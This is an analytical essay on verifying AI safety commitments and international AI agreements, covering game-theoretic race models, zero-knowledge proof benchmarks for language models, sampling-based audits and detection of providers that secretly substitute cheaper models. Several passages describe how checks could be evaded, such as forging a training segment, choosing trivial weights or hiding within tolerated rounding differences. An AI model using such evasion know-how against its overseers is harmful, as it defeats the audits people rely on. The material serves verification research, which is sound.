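- For a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe, the regulator must know the risk itself.

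The ceiling is the closest to what outsiders care about and probably the hardest to verify. As Gan points out, nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, and more chip monitoring won't provide that measurement.

### When monitoring is itself a threat

The 27m that each country pays in Gan's game covers only resources. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that the main obstacle to arms control is the information that monitoring gives away. Inspectors must see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but not so much that they endanger its security. An inspection that shows a military has no banned weapons may also reveal which weapons it does have. Sometimes no level of access meets both requirements, and states then prefer an arms race.

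Gan acknowledges that the game leaves out this cost, but a rough version is easy to add. If the secrets that monitoring exposes cost each country as much as the monitoring itself, the price doubles to 54m and no agreement can start. If another method uses 50% more resources but exposes nothing, the price is 40.5m and cooperation is supportable for nearly six months. A method that uses more resources can therefore be cheaper once the cost of exposed secrets is included, which is the main argument for zero-knowledge proofs and confidential computing between rivals.

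The loss may not depend on how often inspectors come, since a single visit could reveal where a data centre is and how to attack it. At the original price of 27m, a one-off loss of more than 0.64 would rule out an agreement on the first day.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that the problem depends on the technology. Inspectors need more access when its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and that access reveals more when the technology is integrated into a country's economy and armed forces. Both conditions hold for AI, and Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

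Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about an agreement not to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. Such a project would need the largest data centres, which other states could see, and no economy would yet depend on the result. States could also keep the computers that run military AI away from the sites that inspectors visit. Their optimism seems plausible while training needs enormous sites. They concede that the agreement would become harder to verify if developers could spread training over many places or needed far less computing. Companies also use the same kinds of chips to train models and to serve customers, so other states can't tell what a large data centre is doing just by seeing it.

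### How good does verification have to be?

Katzke and Futerman also argue that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back as long as the other does, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that believes its rival will cooperate with probability p expects 10p from cooperating and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so cooperation is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%. Verification can therefore be far from perfect and still give each side enough confidence to cooperate.

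Katzke and Futerman disagree with Gan about what a state gains by racing alone. In Gan's example it gets more than it would from cooperation (3.2 against 2.5), while in theirs it gets much less (2 against 10). They argue that a race could provoke a war between great powers, end in loss of control over the AI, or concentrate so much power that democracy would not survive in the winning country.

In Gan's model, advancing alone gives a payoff of (1 − risk) × 5 − 0.8, which falls below 2.5 once the risk of catastrophe exceeds 34%. With the other numbers unchanged, a government that puts the risk at 40% is in a trust dilemma, while one that accepts Gan's assumption of 20% is in a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman assume that states are rational and well informed about the dangers. If governments disagree about the dangers, I think the one that sees less risk sets the standard that verification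 has to meet.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on AI chips with built-in verification, find a middle position. They set the value of keeping an agreement at 1 and count both losing the race and a catastrophe as 0. Cheating does not pay if

(value of winning) × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × (chance that the cheat wins) < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, a state would need a better than 74% chance of winning to make cheating worthwhile. Quick detection should keep that chance closer to 50%. But if winning is worth twice as much as keeping the agreement, the threshold falls to 56%, so verification must leave a cheater with hardly any advantage. Aarne and Petrie admit that states would probably rather lose to a human rival than to uncontrolled AI, which makes cheating more tempting than their formula implies.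 They also warn that an agreement limited to verification leaves both sides with large stocks of unrestricted chips, so a very fast race could begin if it collapsed.

A large shared danger may not be enough to end the race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Tan, Abraham, Kavner and Moon) finds that cooperation can be stable when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first, but its model describes a choice made before the race begins. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) studies a race already under way and gets a much bleaker result.

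Suppose safe AI is worth 100 to whoever deploys it first, the AI has a 60% chance of being safe, and deploying it costs 10. If it is unsafe, it causes a catastrophe in which each side loses 200, whoever deployed it. The first to deploy expects 60 − 80 − 10 = −30, and the other side expects −80. Going first is therefore better by 50 than letting the rival go first, even though both sides expect a loss. If each side would lose 2,000 in a catastrophe instead, the difference would still be 50, because the loss is the same whoever deploys first.

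This reasoning assumes that one of the two will deploy. If each side could verify that the other was far from ready, it could wait, and the size of the catastrophe would matter again. Tan agrees that reliable monitoring would reduce the pressure to rush early in a race. Near the end, it could increase that pressure, because a country that sees its rival about to finish may deploy an unsafe system first. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with an agreement to share the gains.

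### Will checking keep up with AI?

Gan holds the price of monitoring fixed while computing power grows. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the gap between doing a task and checking it to widen as AI improves. Their two costs, in simplified notation, are:

- cost to automate a task = complexity / (computing × knowledge)
- cost to verify the result = expert's wage × time until errors show / expert's experience

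Doubling the available computing power halves the cost of automation but does not change the cost of verification. Discovering a mistake may take milliseconds in programming and years in investing. Experienced people can judge results sooner, but their higher wages may exceed the value of the time they save. Automation can also remove the junior jobs in which people gain that experience.

Catalini and colleagues call a task verifiable only if checking it costs less than a verification budget, the most anyone will pay for safety. Gan's upper bound works similarly. When checking exceeds the budget, a company may still profit from deploying the AI unchecked, because other people bear part of the harm. Using one AI to check another can save money, but Catalini and colleagues warn that it can create false confidence if both miss the same errors.

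Their argument applies to some safety commitments much more than others. It mainly concerns people judging whether an AI did what its users wanted. Human audits depend on that kind of judgement, as does deciding whether a safety test was any good. A computer can check a zero-knowledge proof or a fingerprint of a model's weights without using an expert's time. Producing the proof takes a lot of computing, but it should get cheaper as computing does, unless models grow fast enough to cancel the saving.

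## Benchmarks of zero-knowledge proofs for AI models

A zero-knowledge proof that a model gave a certain answer takes far more computing to produce than the answer. The fastest provers that developers had described by November 2026 take roughly 40 to 90 times as long as the model takes to run, and earlier ones take hundreds or thousands of times as long. Proofs take this long because a developer has to convert the model's computation into a form that can be checked mathematically, and AI chips process that form inefficiently.

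### How to prove a neural network's answer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies matrices (tables of numbers) that hold the model's weights by values from the layer before. In between, it applies non-linear functions such as softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities. A typical prover deals with this in five steps:

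1. It replaces the model's arithmetic with arithmetic over a finite field, in which whole numbers wrap round at a prime number p, as hours do on a clock. With p = 7, for example, 5 + 4 = 2. Models normally compute with rounded decimals, called floating-point numbers, so the developer first has to convert everything to whole numbers.
2. It runs the model and records every intermediate value.
3. It makes a fingerprint of the weights, which it can reuse, and another of the recorded values.
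4. It proves the matrix products with a method called sumcheck and the non-linear functions with lookup tables.
5. It "opens" the fingerprints at a few random points. This proves what value the hidden data give there without revealing the data.

Sumcheck convinces a verifier of the total of a long list of hidden numbers without the verifier adding them up. Suppose the hidden numbers are 3, 5, 2 and 7, and the prover claims that their total is 17. The prover labels them (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and finds a formula that gives the right number at each label:

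f(x, y) = 3 − x + 2y + 3xy

The formula also has values at other points, such as (10, 4), and the check relies on these. With numbers small enough that nothing wraps round, it goes like this:

1. The prover sends g(x) = f(x, 0) + f(x, 1) = 8 + x. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 8 + 9 = 17.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 10, and works out g(10) = 18.
3. The prover sends h(y) = f(10, y) = −7 + 32y. The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = −7 + 25 = 18.
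4. The verifier picks a random y, say 4, and works out h(4) = 121.
5. The prover opens the fingerprint of the hidden numbers at (10, 4), which confirms that f(10, 4) is 121.

A prover who claimed a total of 18 would have to send a false line instead of 8 + x. Two different lines cross at most once, so the false line almost certainly gives a wrong value at a random x. The prover then has to send a false h, and the last step exposes this because the fingerprint fixes the true value. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) draws the random numbers from a field with about 2^124 elements, so a cheating prover has practically no chance of getting one that hides the error.

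Doubling the length of the list adds one round, so a million numbers take 20 rounds. The method suits neural networks because each entry in a matrix product is a sum of products. In this basic form the verifier learns a few values of f, but zero-knowledge versions hide those too.

For a non-linear function, the prover and verifier agree on a table of all valid pairs of input and output. The prover then shows that every hidden pair s occurs in the table. If m is the number of times the prover used the table entry t, the following must hold at a random number β:

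Σ 1/(β + s) = Σ m/(β + t)

The left side runs over the hidden pairs and the right side over the table. A pair that is not in the table adds a term on the left that has no match on the right, except by a very rare coincidence. *VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses tables with 65,536 rows. Softmax inputs don't fit into a table of that size, so the prover splits each one into five parts and looks up each part separately.

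### Why AI chips are slow at this

GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, get most of their speed from circuits that multiply matrices of 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. As Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain, proving makes little use of those circuits:

- Numbers in a finite field are about 256 bits long in many provers and 31 to 64 bits in recent ones. A GPU has to multiply 256-bit numbers in many small pieces.
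- Recording the intermediate values takes enormous amounts of memory. For a text of 16,384 tokens and a model with 32 billion weights, Solberg's prover has to account for about 600 billion values, which neither the GPU nor its host computer can hold at once.
- Sumcheck makes repeated passes over long lists. In tests by Xia and colleagues, it used up the GPU's capacity for whole-number instructions while it used only 31–59% of the achievable memory bandwidth.
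- Lookups involve divisions that the GPU carries out in batches, and parallel calculations often have to wait for each other.
- Fingerprints cover all of this data. Making and proving a single fingerprint of 268 million numbers took 463 seconds on a high-end server processor.

Shorter numbers are faster but create a security problem. With p = 7, the numbers 3 and 10 count as the same, so a prover could pass off one as the other. Solberg's p is about 2^31, and a single sum inside a large model can reach 2^29 or 2^30, so every step needs an extra proof that no value has wrapped around.

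### Measured slowdowns

Xia and colleagues tested six provers with public code. zkLLM and DeepProve prove inference, the running of a finished model. VeriLoRA proves fine-tuning that changes only a small add-on to the model, and VeriDP proves that a training step added the promised privacy noise. In these tests, Expander and ZKTorch proved only one block of a model. Most results are medians of three runs, though some of the longest configurations ran once. The team measured the slowdown by comparing proving with the same computation in ordinary software on the same machine.

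| Prover and task | Input | Proving time | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model | 1,024 tokens | 33.6 s | 341× |
| zkLLM, the same layer | 2,048 tokens | 47.8 s | 249× |
| VeriLoRA, one fine-tuning step, 7 billion parameters | 64 tokens | 38.0 s | 5,000× |
| VeriLoRA, the same step | 512 tokens | 76.1 s | 9,000× |
| VeriLoRA, the same step | 2,048 tokens | 253 s | 11,100× |
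| VeriDP, one training step, 17 and 513 parameters | not applicable | 0.11 and 0.16 s | 92× and 143× |
| DeepProve, 270 million parameters | 64 tokens | 270 s | no baseline |
| DeepProve, the same model | 1,024 tokens | 1,278 s | no baseline |

The zkLLM figures are for one layer out of 32. At 2,048 tokens, all the layers together would take about 25.5 minutes.

The VeriLoRA slowdowns probably overstate how much proving slows a complete fine-tuning step. Dividing the proving times by the slowdowns gives an ordinary step of 8 to 23 milliseconds. An Nvidia A100, the type of GPU used, cannot run 2,048 tokens through a model of this size even once in 23 milliseconds, so the baseline seems to cover only part of the model. Liao and colleagues timed an ordinary step at 1.12 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model, and 253 seconds is about 226 times as long. They describe their own system as about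 three orders of magnitude slower than unproved fine-tuning, but their timings for a 3-billion-parameter model, 122 seconds against 0.89, give a slowdown of 137 times.

Opening the fingerprint of VeriLoRA's fixed weights took about 11.5 seconds at every length from 64 to 2,048 tokens, so this step takes less time per token on longer inputs. Opening the fingerprints of the intermediate values took longer as the input grew, rising from 6.2 to 54.6 seconds. No single step was the slowest in all six provers. Sumcheck took 80–85% of the time in Expander, fingerprinting took 56% in ZKTorch, and recording intermediate values took 44% in zkLLM at 2,048 tokens.

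Memory often determines whether a proof is possible at all. VeriLoRA reports that one fine-tuning step on a 13-billion-parameter model at 2,048 tokens needed 45 gigabytes, which is too much for a 40-gigabyte GPU. An 80-gigabyte GPU finished in 327 seconds. DeepProve stopped on the 40-gigabyte GPU while fingerprinting the model. It worked on the 80-gigabyte GPU for a 270-million-parameter model, although the host computer's memory use rose from 60 to 260 gigabytes as the text grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens. DeepProve failed on a 7-billion-parameter model in every configuration.

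### Could better engineering or special chips close the gap?

Xia and colleagues made four changes to zkLLM that looked like obvious improvements, but the time to prove one layer only fell from 29.1 seconds to 29.0. Keeping the prover running between stages saved 2.3 seconds, and keeping intermediate values on the GPU instead of the disk saved 1.3. However, a supposedly faster algorithm for one cryptographic step added 1.3 seconds, and a new way of recording values added 2.2. On another server, the new way of recording values saved 4.8 seconds, so the result is better evidence of how unpredictable such changes are than of how fast a prover could become.

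Special chips have a similar problem. Xia and colleagues reviewed 20 designs for speeding up proofs, some with reported gains of over 1,000 times. Those gains are usually measured against an ordinary processor, and often for only one operation. A design called Chimera made sumcheck about eight times faster, but the complete proof only 1.27 to 1.64 times faster, because fingerprinting then took most of the time. In zkLLM, opening fingerprints took 35.9% of the proving time at 1,024 tokens, so a chip that did this instantly would make the proof only 1.56 times faster.

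Only three of the 20 designs came with any reported test on a neural network, and none of those networks was a language model. Proof methods also change quickly, so a chip designed for one method may be obsolete before it ships. GPUs that AI companies already own seem more promising, especially if provers can use their matrix circuits. One system that uses these circuits has a reported 36-fold gain over an ordinary GPU prover.

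New proof designs have brought larger gains than either approach. Xia and colleagues found no public hash-based prover that could handle a whole language model, so nearly all of their full-scale results come from an older family of methods. Solberg's hash-based system, published the same month, proves all 64 layers of a 32-billion-parameter model for a 4,096-token text in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as running the same integer version of the model.

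### What the published systems prove

Developers' own figures cover very different tasks. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) is designed to support many types of model on an ordinary server, while *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) focuses on proving every token of an answer. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) splits the proof by layer so that several machines can work on it at once. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is a system for auditors that proves how well a finished model scores on texts the auditor picks.

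noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* examines the figures that the start-up Attestable gave when it announced its prover in August 2026. Solberg compares Anthropic's FlashProve with *Sable*.

| System | What the proof covers | Model | Hardware | Reported speed | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion parameters | One A100 GPU | 803 s | Xia and colleagues |
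| ZKTorch | One pass over a single token | LLaMA-2, 7 billion | 64-thread server, 4 terabytes of memory | 2,646 s | Chen and colleagues |
| DeepProve | A whole generated answer | GPT-2, 124 million; Gemma 3, 270 million | Servers without GPUs | 174 and 86 tokens a minute | Gailly and colleagues |
| NanoZK | One block of a model of width 128 | Small GPT-2 variant | One processor | 94 s | Wang |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step on one example | 3 to 13 billion | One A100 GPU | 122–249 s | Liao and colleagues |
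| zkLLMPoT | A model's score on 512 tokens, main operations only | 1.1–1.5 billion; 13 billion | One A100 GPU | 41–59 s; 131 s | Liang and colleagues |
| Attestable | Inference over 16,000 tokens | Gemma 4, 31 billion | One H100 GPU | 53 tokens a second | noze |
| Sable | A whole generated answer | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 s | Solberg |
| FlashProve | By default, the token that follows a 1,024-token text | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | One H100 GPU | 111 tokens of text a second | Solberg |

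Ranking these rows by speed would be misleading because the hardware ranges from one processor to GPUs of different generations, and the provers differ in security level and in how coarsely they round the model. Some figures also leave out part of the work. VeriLoRA's, for example, excludes the 156 to 554 seconds needed to fingerprint the weights. The zkLLMPoT times are sums of separate benchmarks for the main operations. Wang measured complete blocks only up to a width of 128, and the figure of about 68 seconds for each of GPT-2's 768-wide blocks is a projection for a GPU.

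"Tokens a second" also has more than one meaning. FlashProve processes 24 texts at a time, so a batch with 1,024 tokens per text takes about 221 seconds at 111 tokens a second. By default, it checks 24 tokens, one for each text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. Solberg's proof covers every generated token and the point where the answer stopped.

Proofs also vary in size. A zkLLM proof is under 200 kilobytes, Attestable reports 4 to 8 megabytes, a FlashProve proof is about 19 megabytes, and Solberg's are 106 to 477 megabytes. Checking one of Solberg's proofs takes 19 to 56 seconds on one processor core, a delay that an auditor can accept more easily than a chatbot user waiting for a reply.

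### Why a long answer no longer takes weeks

ZKTorch takes 2,646 seconds to prove one token, so a 1,000-token answer would take about a month to prove if the prover started again for every token. Estimates that depend on this assumption made zero-knowledge proofs look hopeless for language models.

A model has to write its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before. The prover already has the finished answer, so it can run the model once over the prompt and answer, and check at each position that the model's output leads to the next token. If it instead made a separate proof for each of 1,000 tokens, each covering the whole answer up to that point, it would go through 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 positions instead of 1,000, and would open the fingerprint of the weights 1,000 times instead of once.

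In measurements, longer outputs took less proving time per token. When Xia and colleagues raised the length of DeepProve's answers from 32 to 512 tokens, proving time rose from 352 to 1,319 seconds, so the time per generated token fell from 11 seconds to 2.6. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) used DeepProve on GPT-2 and found that going from 4 to 32 tokens multiplied proving time by only about 1.8. Text length still affected proving time much more than the precision of the weights did.

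The saving is limited because one large proof needs more memory than many small ones. Attention, the part of a model's work that compares every token with all earlier ones, also grows with the square of the number of tokens. In Solberg's longest proofs, of 16,384 tokens, it makes up about half of the total.

### What a valid proof leaves out

In most of these systems, the proof covers a whole-number copy of the model rather than the floating-point model that companies normally serve, and the copy can behave differently. In Solberg's test on Wikipedia text, the copy and the original had the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. With two newer models, the copy scored within 1.7 percentage points of the original on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so its answers may be about as good even where the wording differs. Still, a safety test of the original does not automatically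 apply to the copy. A company could avoid this problem by testing and serving the whole-number version, if its customers accept the loss of accuracy.

Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that if the company serves the original instead, the two versions drift apart on long texts, and an honest company then can't produce a proof for some answers. Whether a proof exists also depends on the model's hidden values, so each failure reveals a little about them. Song instead proposes recording the floating-point calculation and proving only a random selection of its parts, allowing for normal rounding errors.

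Song's method is designed to tolerate some cheating, and at its default setting a provider could skip just under half of the computation for an answer and still pass. If half of the computation's parts are wrong, a sample of k parts misses them all with probability (1/2)^k, so 105 samples are enough even against a provider that tries 2^64 times. Lowering the threshold to a tenth requires 691 samples and about 6.6 times as much work. The strongest evidence so far also comes from a small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and proving an answer from it took 450 seconds.

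Software errors can undermine a proof whose mathematics is sound. When Xia and colleagues altered the weights in the restructured zkLLM code they were timing, the proof still passed, because the code did not tie the weights' values to the claim. A verifier using that code would have learned nothing about which model ran. Anthropic's developers reduced this risk for FlashProve by proving its protocol in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They tested the code that carries out the protocol but did not prove it correct.

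Outsiders cannot examine Attestable's mathematics. According to noze, the company's technical post does not name the proof system or analyze how hard it would be to make a false proof. The company labels its speeds "alpha results", and in August there was no public software that others could use to repeat them. For a safety commitment, Attestable's 53 tokens a second is less useful than a slower speed from a system that others can inspect.

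A valid proof can also mislead. Xia and colleagues describe an attack in which a provider keeps the advertised number of parameters but chooses weights that make most of the calculation trivial. The proof passes because the provider did run that model. The attack fails if the fingerprint belongs to a model that an auditor has tested, which is one reason to prove test results and served answers together.

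### Which promises are within reach?

Proving a test result looks feasible for models of the size in the table. A test with 1,000 questions, at 1,000 tokens per question including its answer, comes to a million tokens. At the speed of Solberg's 4,096-token proof, one GPU would need a little over six hours for each model. If another model grades the answers, the company would have to prove the grading too.

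Liang and colleagues add a rule that the company must publish the fingerprint of its weights before the auditor chooses the questions, so the company can't adjust the model to the test. The company eventually sees the questions, so the auditor needs new ones for the next model.

Proving a random sample of the answers given to customers is also plausible. With a prover that takes 45 times as long as running the model, proving one answer in a thousand adds about 4.5% to the company's computing, and proving one in a hundred adds 45%. If a company secretly used a cheaper model for 10% of answers, 50 randomly chosen proofs would have a 99.5% chance of exposing it. As with sampled re-execution, the company must not be able to predict the selection, and it must publish hash commitments to its records before the selection is made.

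A proof for a closed model must also hide the weights. Each of Solberg's proofs reveals a little about them, and roughly 20,000 proofs would be enough to reveal them. FlashProve hides the weights, and its use on a 401-billion-parameter model suggests that size alone doesn't rule out proofs for large models. But every model in the table has openly available weights, so nobody has yet shown such a proof for a closed frontier model.

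Proving every answer is still far too expensive for most uses. A company would need dozens of GPUs producing proofs for every GPU serving customers. Song puts FlashProve's proving time per GPU at 71 to 93 times what a production server needs just to read the text. One published fingerprint of FlashProve's weights can also cover at most 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million texts. A popular service would soon reach that limit. Wang likewise intends NanoZK for audits, samples and important decisions that can wait some minutes, and excludes live conversation.

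Proving full training is much further from being practical. VeriLoRA takes 253 seconds to prove a fine-tuning step on 2,048 tokens for a 7-billion-parameter model. Ordinary training changes all the weights, not just a small add-on. Even if a step of it took no longer to prove, proving training on a trillion tokens would take about 3,900 years of GPU time for a model of that size, and frontier models are much larger.

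Liang and colleagues prove only how the finished model performs, so the proof takes the same time however long the training lasted. Such a proof could support a promise that a model refuses certain requests or lacks certain knowledge, as far as the auditor's questions can test this. It could not verify a limit on training, because it does not show how much computing the company used or which data it left out.

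## Recording everything and checking a sample

A company can avoid most of the work of proving a computation by having only a sample of it checked. It publishes hash commitments to its intermediate results during the computation, and a verifier later picks random parts to be repeated or proved.

The usual way to fingerprint so much data is a Merkle tree. The company hashes each piece of data, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains, called the root. Changing any piece changes the root, so the company only has to publish the root. To show later that a piece was in the record, it reveals the piece and one hash from each level of the tree below the root, or 20 hashes for a million pieces.

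### How many checks are enough?

If a company falsifies a fraction f of the steps and the verifier checks n steps at random, the chance of finding at least one false step is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

| Share of steps falsified | Chance that 300 checks find it | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost exactly 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | 0.03% | About 3 million |

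The formula does not include the length of the computation. Checking 300 steps works as well for a run of ten million steps as for one of 100,000, so a smaller fraction of the steps needs checking in a longer run.

Sampling suits promises that a company would have to break often to gain anything. Suppose a provider spends $100 million a year on answering customers, and could halve the cost of an answer by secretly using a smaller model. Doing this for 1% of answers would save $500,000 a year, and 300 checks would have about a 95% chance of exposing it. Doing it for one answer in a million would almost certainly go unnoticed, but would save only $50. A much lower chance of detection can still deter cheating, as in Gan's game, where 32% was enough. Sampling is much weaker for promises that a single breach would ruin, such as a promise to keep forbidden documents out of the training data.

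Checking a sample has an extra weakness when applied to training, because each step starts where the last one ended. Suppose a company records the state of a model every 100 steps during a run of 100,000 steps, dividing the run into 1,000 segments. After segment 400, it could train on forbidden data for a week and then record the result as the end of segment 401. Rerunning any other segment would still reproduce its recorded result. A verifier who checked 30 segments at random would have only a 3% chance of finding the false one. It would be better to start with segments that took unusually long or changed the model unusually much.

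*SciCheck* (2026), a scheme for checking scientists' training runs, suggests what the record has to contain. For each segment, the scientist saves the model's full state at the start, a list of the data used and the weights at the end. After each pass through the data, the scientist publishes a Merkle root. A number that did not exist when the root was published, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain, then determines which segments to check. The scientist can delete the records of the other segments, so the disk never holds more than one pass and the chosen segments. To check a segment, the verifier repeats it and measures how far the result is from the recorded weights, relative to how far the weights moved during the segment.

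In *OVIG*, segment length is adjustable. Longer segments mean fewer saved states but more work per check. For a model with 405 billion weights at two bytes each, saving the weights every 100 steps of a 100,000-step run would take about 811 terabytes. Saving them every 1,000 steps would take about 82 terabytes, but each check would repeat ten times as many steps. Hashing this much data piece by piece would also slow training. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that splits the data into chunks, hashes them all at once on the GPUs and combines the results on an ordinary processor.

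### Why honest repeats give different answers

Repeating a computation to check it is difficult on GPUs because the same program often gives different results. Computers round decimals after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. A GPU splits a long sum into pieces, and the order in which it combines them can depend on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests it is handling. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, the choice of parts can also depend on other customers' requests.

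These differences are tiny, but a language model writes one token at a time, and one different token can change everything after it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab gave a large model the same prompt 1,000 times with all deliberate randomness turned off and got 80 different answers.

A verifier can either tolerate small differences or require the company to make its results exactly repeatable. A company could hide some cheating within the tolerated differences, but making results exactly repeatable slows the company down.

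### Checking answers to customers

Karvonen and colleagues chose tolerance, but found a way to leave the cheat very little room. A language model gives each possible next token a score. The software then adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. In their method, Token-DiFR, the provider and the verifier share the seed, a number that determines all of this noise. The check goes like this:

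1. The provider answers as usual and returns the text.
2. The verifier runs a trusted copy of the model over the prompt and the finished answer in one pass. This often handles three to five times as many tokens a second as writing an answer does.
3. At each position, the verifier adds the same noise and subtracts the total of the provider's token from the highest total. The difference is zero if both picked the same token, small if rounding tipped a close contest, and larger if the provider's token was never close to winning.
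4. The verifier averages the differences over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest runs.

The provider does no extra computing. In tests on three open models, over 98% of an honest provider's tokens matched the verifier's exactly. Token-DiFR could distinguish a 4-bit copy of a model from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens (an AUC above 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). It typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, where the provider lowered only the precision of the model's working memory of earlier tokens. It also detected a trick that defeated a simpler test, in which the provider adjusts the randomness of a cheaper model until its answers look as probable, on average, as genuine ones.

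The test is less sensitive when hardware differs. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the average difference could reliably reveal a small change in the randomness setting, from 1.0 to 1.1, when the provider and the verifier had the same equipment and software, but not when the honest runs came from two types of GPU. Honest results from one common software package differed from the others about as much as the working-memory change did, so the team left that package out of the main comparison. Because honest results can vary this much, someone has to decide which differences count as cheating.

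Activation fingerprints need far fewer tokens. Activations are a model's internal values, thousands of numbers for each token. The provider compresses them into a few numbers, using a random formula that the verifier also knows, and sends these with the answer. The verifier recomputes the numbers and measures how far the two sets differ. Two tokens were enough to detect a 4-bit copy. But the fingerprint shows only that the genuine model read the text, not that it wrote the text. A provider could write the answer with a model that needs less computing, then run the genuine model over it. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this removes the reason to cheat, since the provider still has to run the genuine model. That seems mostly right, although reading a text takes less computing time than writing it, so some saving may remain.

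Both methods require the verifier to hold the model's weights, but the protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) does not. The provider publishes one fingerprint of the weights and, for each answer, one fingerprint of all the activations. The verifier picks a random value in the output, then randomly picks one of the values used to compute it, and so on back to the prompt. At each step, the provider reveals the inputs and weights involved, and the verifier repeats the calculation.

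For a model with 7 billion parameters, the provider took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the activations. Producing a full zkLLM proof on the same computer took 388.3 seconds, about 67,000 times as long. Verification took 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for zkLLM, but the new proofs were larger, at 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes. The comparison also uses an older prover, zkLLM, which is much slower than FlashProve.

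The protocol is fast because it checks very little, and it can work because a different model usually leaves differences throughout the record. In tests, the base and chat versions of the same model differed on every path the team tried, and attempts to forge a matching record failed in about 3.5 million path checks. But if a provider alters a single value in a layer of 4,096, one path has at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of catching it, so a 95% chance of detection would take about 12,000 paths. Anchuri and colleagues leave open how to secure language models against arbitrary cheating. Each proof also reveals some of the model's weights, so a company with a closed model would need a zero-knowledge version.

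### Checking a frontier training run

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), partial re-running can verify practically all properties of a training run, including the model's architecture, settings and data. This requires the developer to give the full record to a data centre that both sides trust. The verifier also has to rule out a forged record that leads to the same model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists constraints that would make such forgeries harder. For example, the order of the training data should be verifiably random, and the model should improve during training at about the rate expected for its size and the amount of computing used.

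A frontier company would be reluctant to hand over a full record. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose that the company keep the record and use zero-knowledge proofs only for the parts an auditor picks:

1. Before training, the company publishes a fingerprint of the model's architecture, initial weights and dataset. The auditor then picks random training examples, and the company proves that it carried out one training step on them as declared.
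2. During training, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step. Network taps, devices that copy passing traffic, hash the messages between servers. In the strongest version the auditor owns the taps, which makes it much harder for the company to invent a record of computing that never happened.
3. The auditor picks a step, a set of values and some random positions in it. The company reloads the weights and repeats the step. It then proves that the values at those positions match the published fingerprints and follow from their inputs.
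4. Each proof also updates a running total of the computing used. If the total exceeds the limit the company promised, the company can't produce a valid proof.

Checking 4,605 positions leaves a chance of about 10^−20 of missing a set in which 1% of values are false. The proof covers the GPU's own rounded arithmetic, so the company doesn't need a whole-number copy of the model.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the cost for a model with 405 billion parameters and a training budget of $100 million:

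| Item | Share of the budget | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making GPU results exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a model with 7 billion parameters |
| Hashing intermediate values | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate for an optimised program |
| Proofs of the sampled parts | About 0.33% | Estimate |
| Storing recent weights | Under 0.1% | Estimate |

The total is about 2–10% of the cost of a $100 million training run, or $2 million to $10 million. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that full zero-knowledge proofs of training would multiply the cost by about 500,000, turning $100 million into $50 trillion. However, a full proof would cover every operation, while the cheaper design gives only a statistical guarantee.

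The largest item was measured on only eight GPUs and a much smaller model. It also grew with the length of the training texts, from 1.6% at 2,048 tokens to 3.9% at 4,096 and 8.2% at 8,192, so longer texts might push it above 10%. The measurement leaves out a common technique in which several GPUs in one server share the work of each layer. The repeatable settings available for that technique reduced communication speed by 64–89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think this could add 6–10% to the time for a step, although GPUs may avoid much of this delay by computing while they communicate. A less optimised hashing program would have an overhead of 1.6–3.3% instead of 0.5–1.5%.

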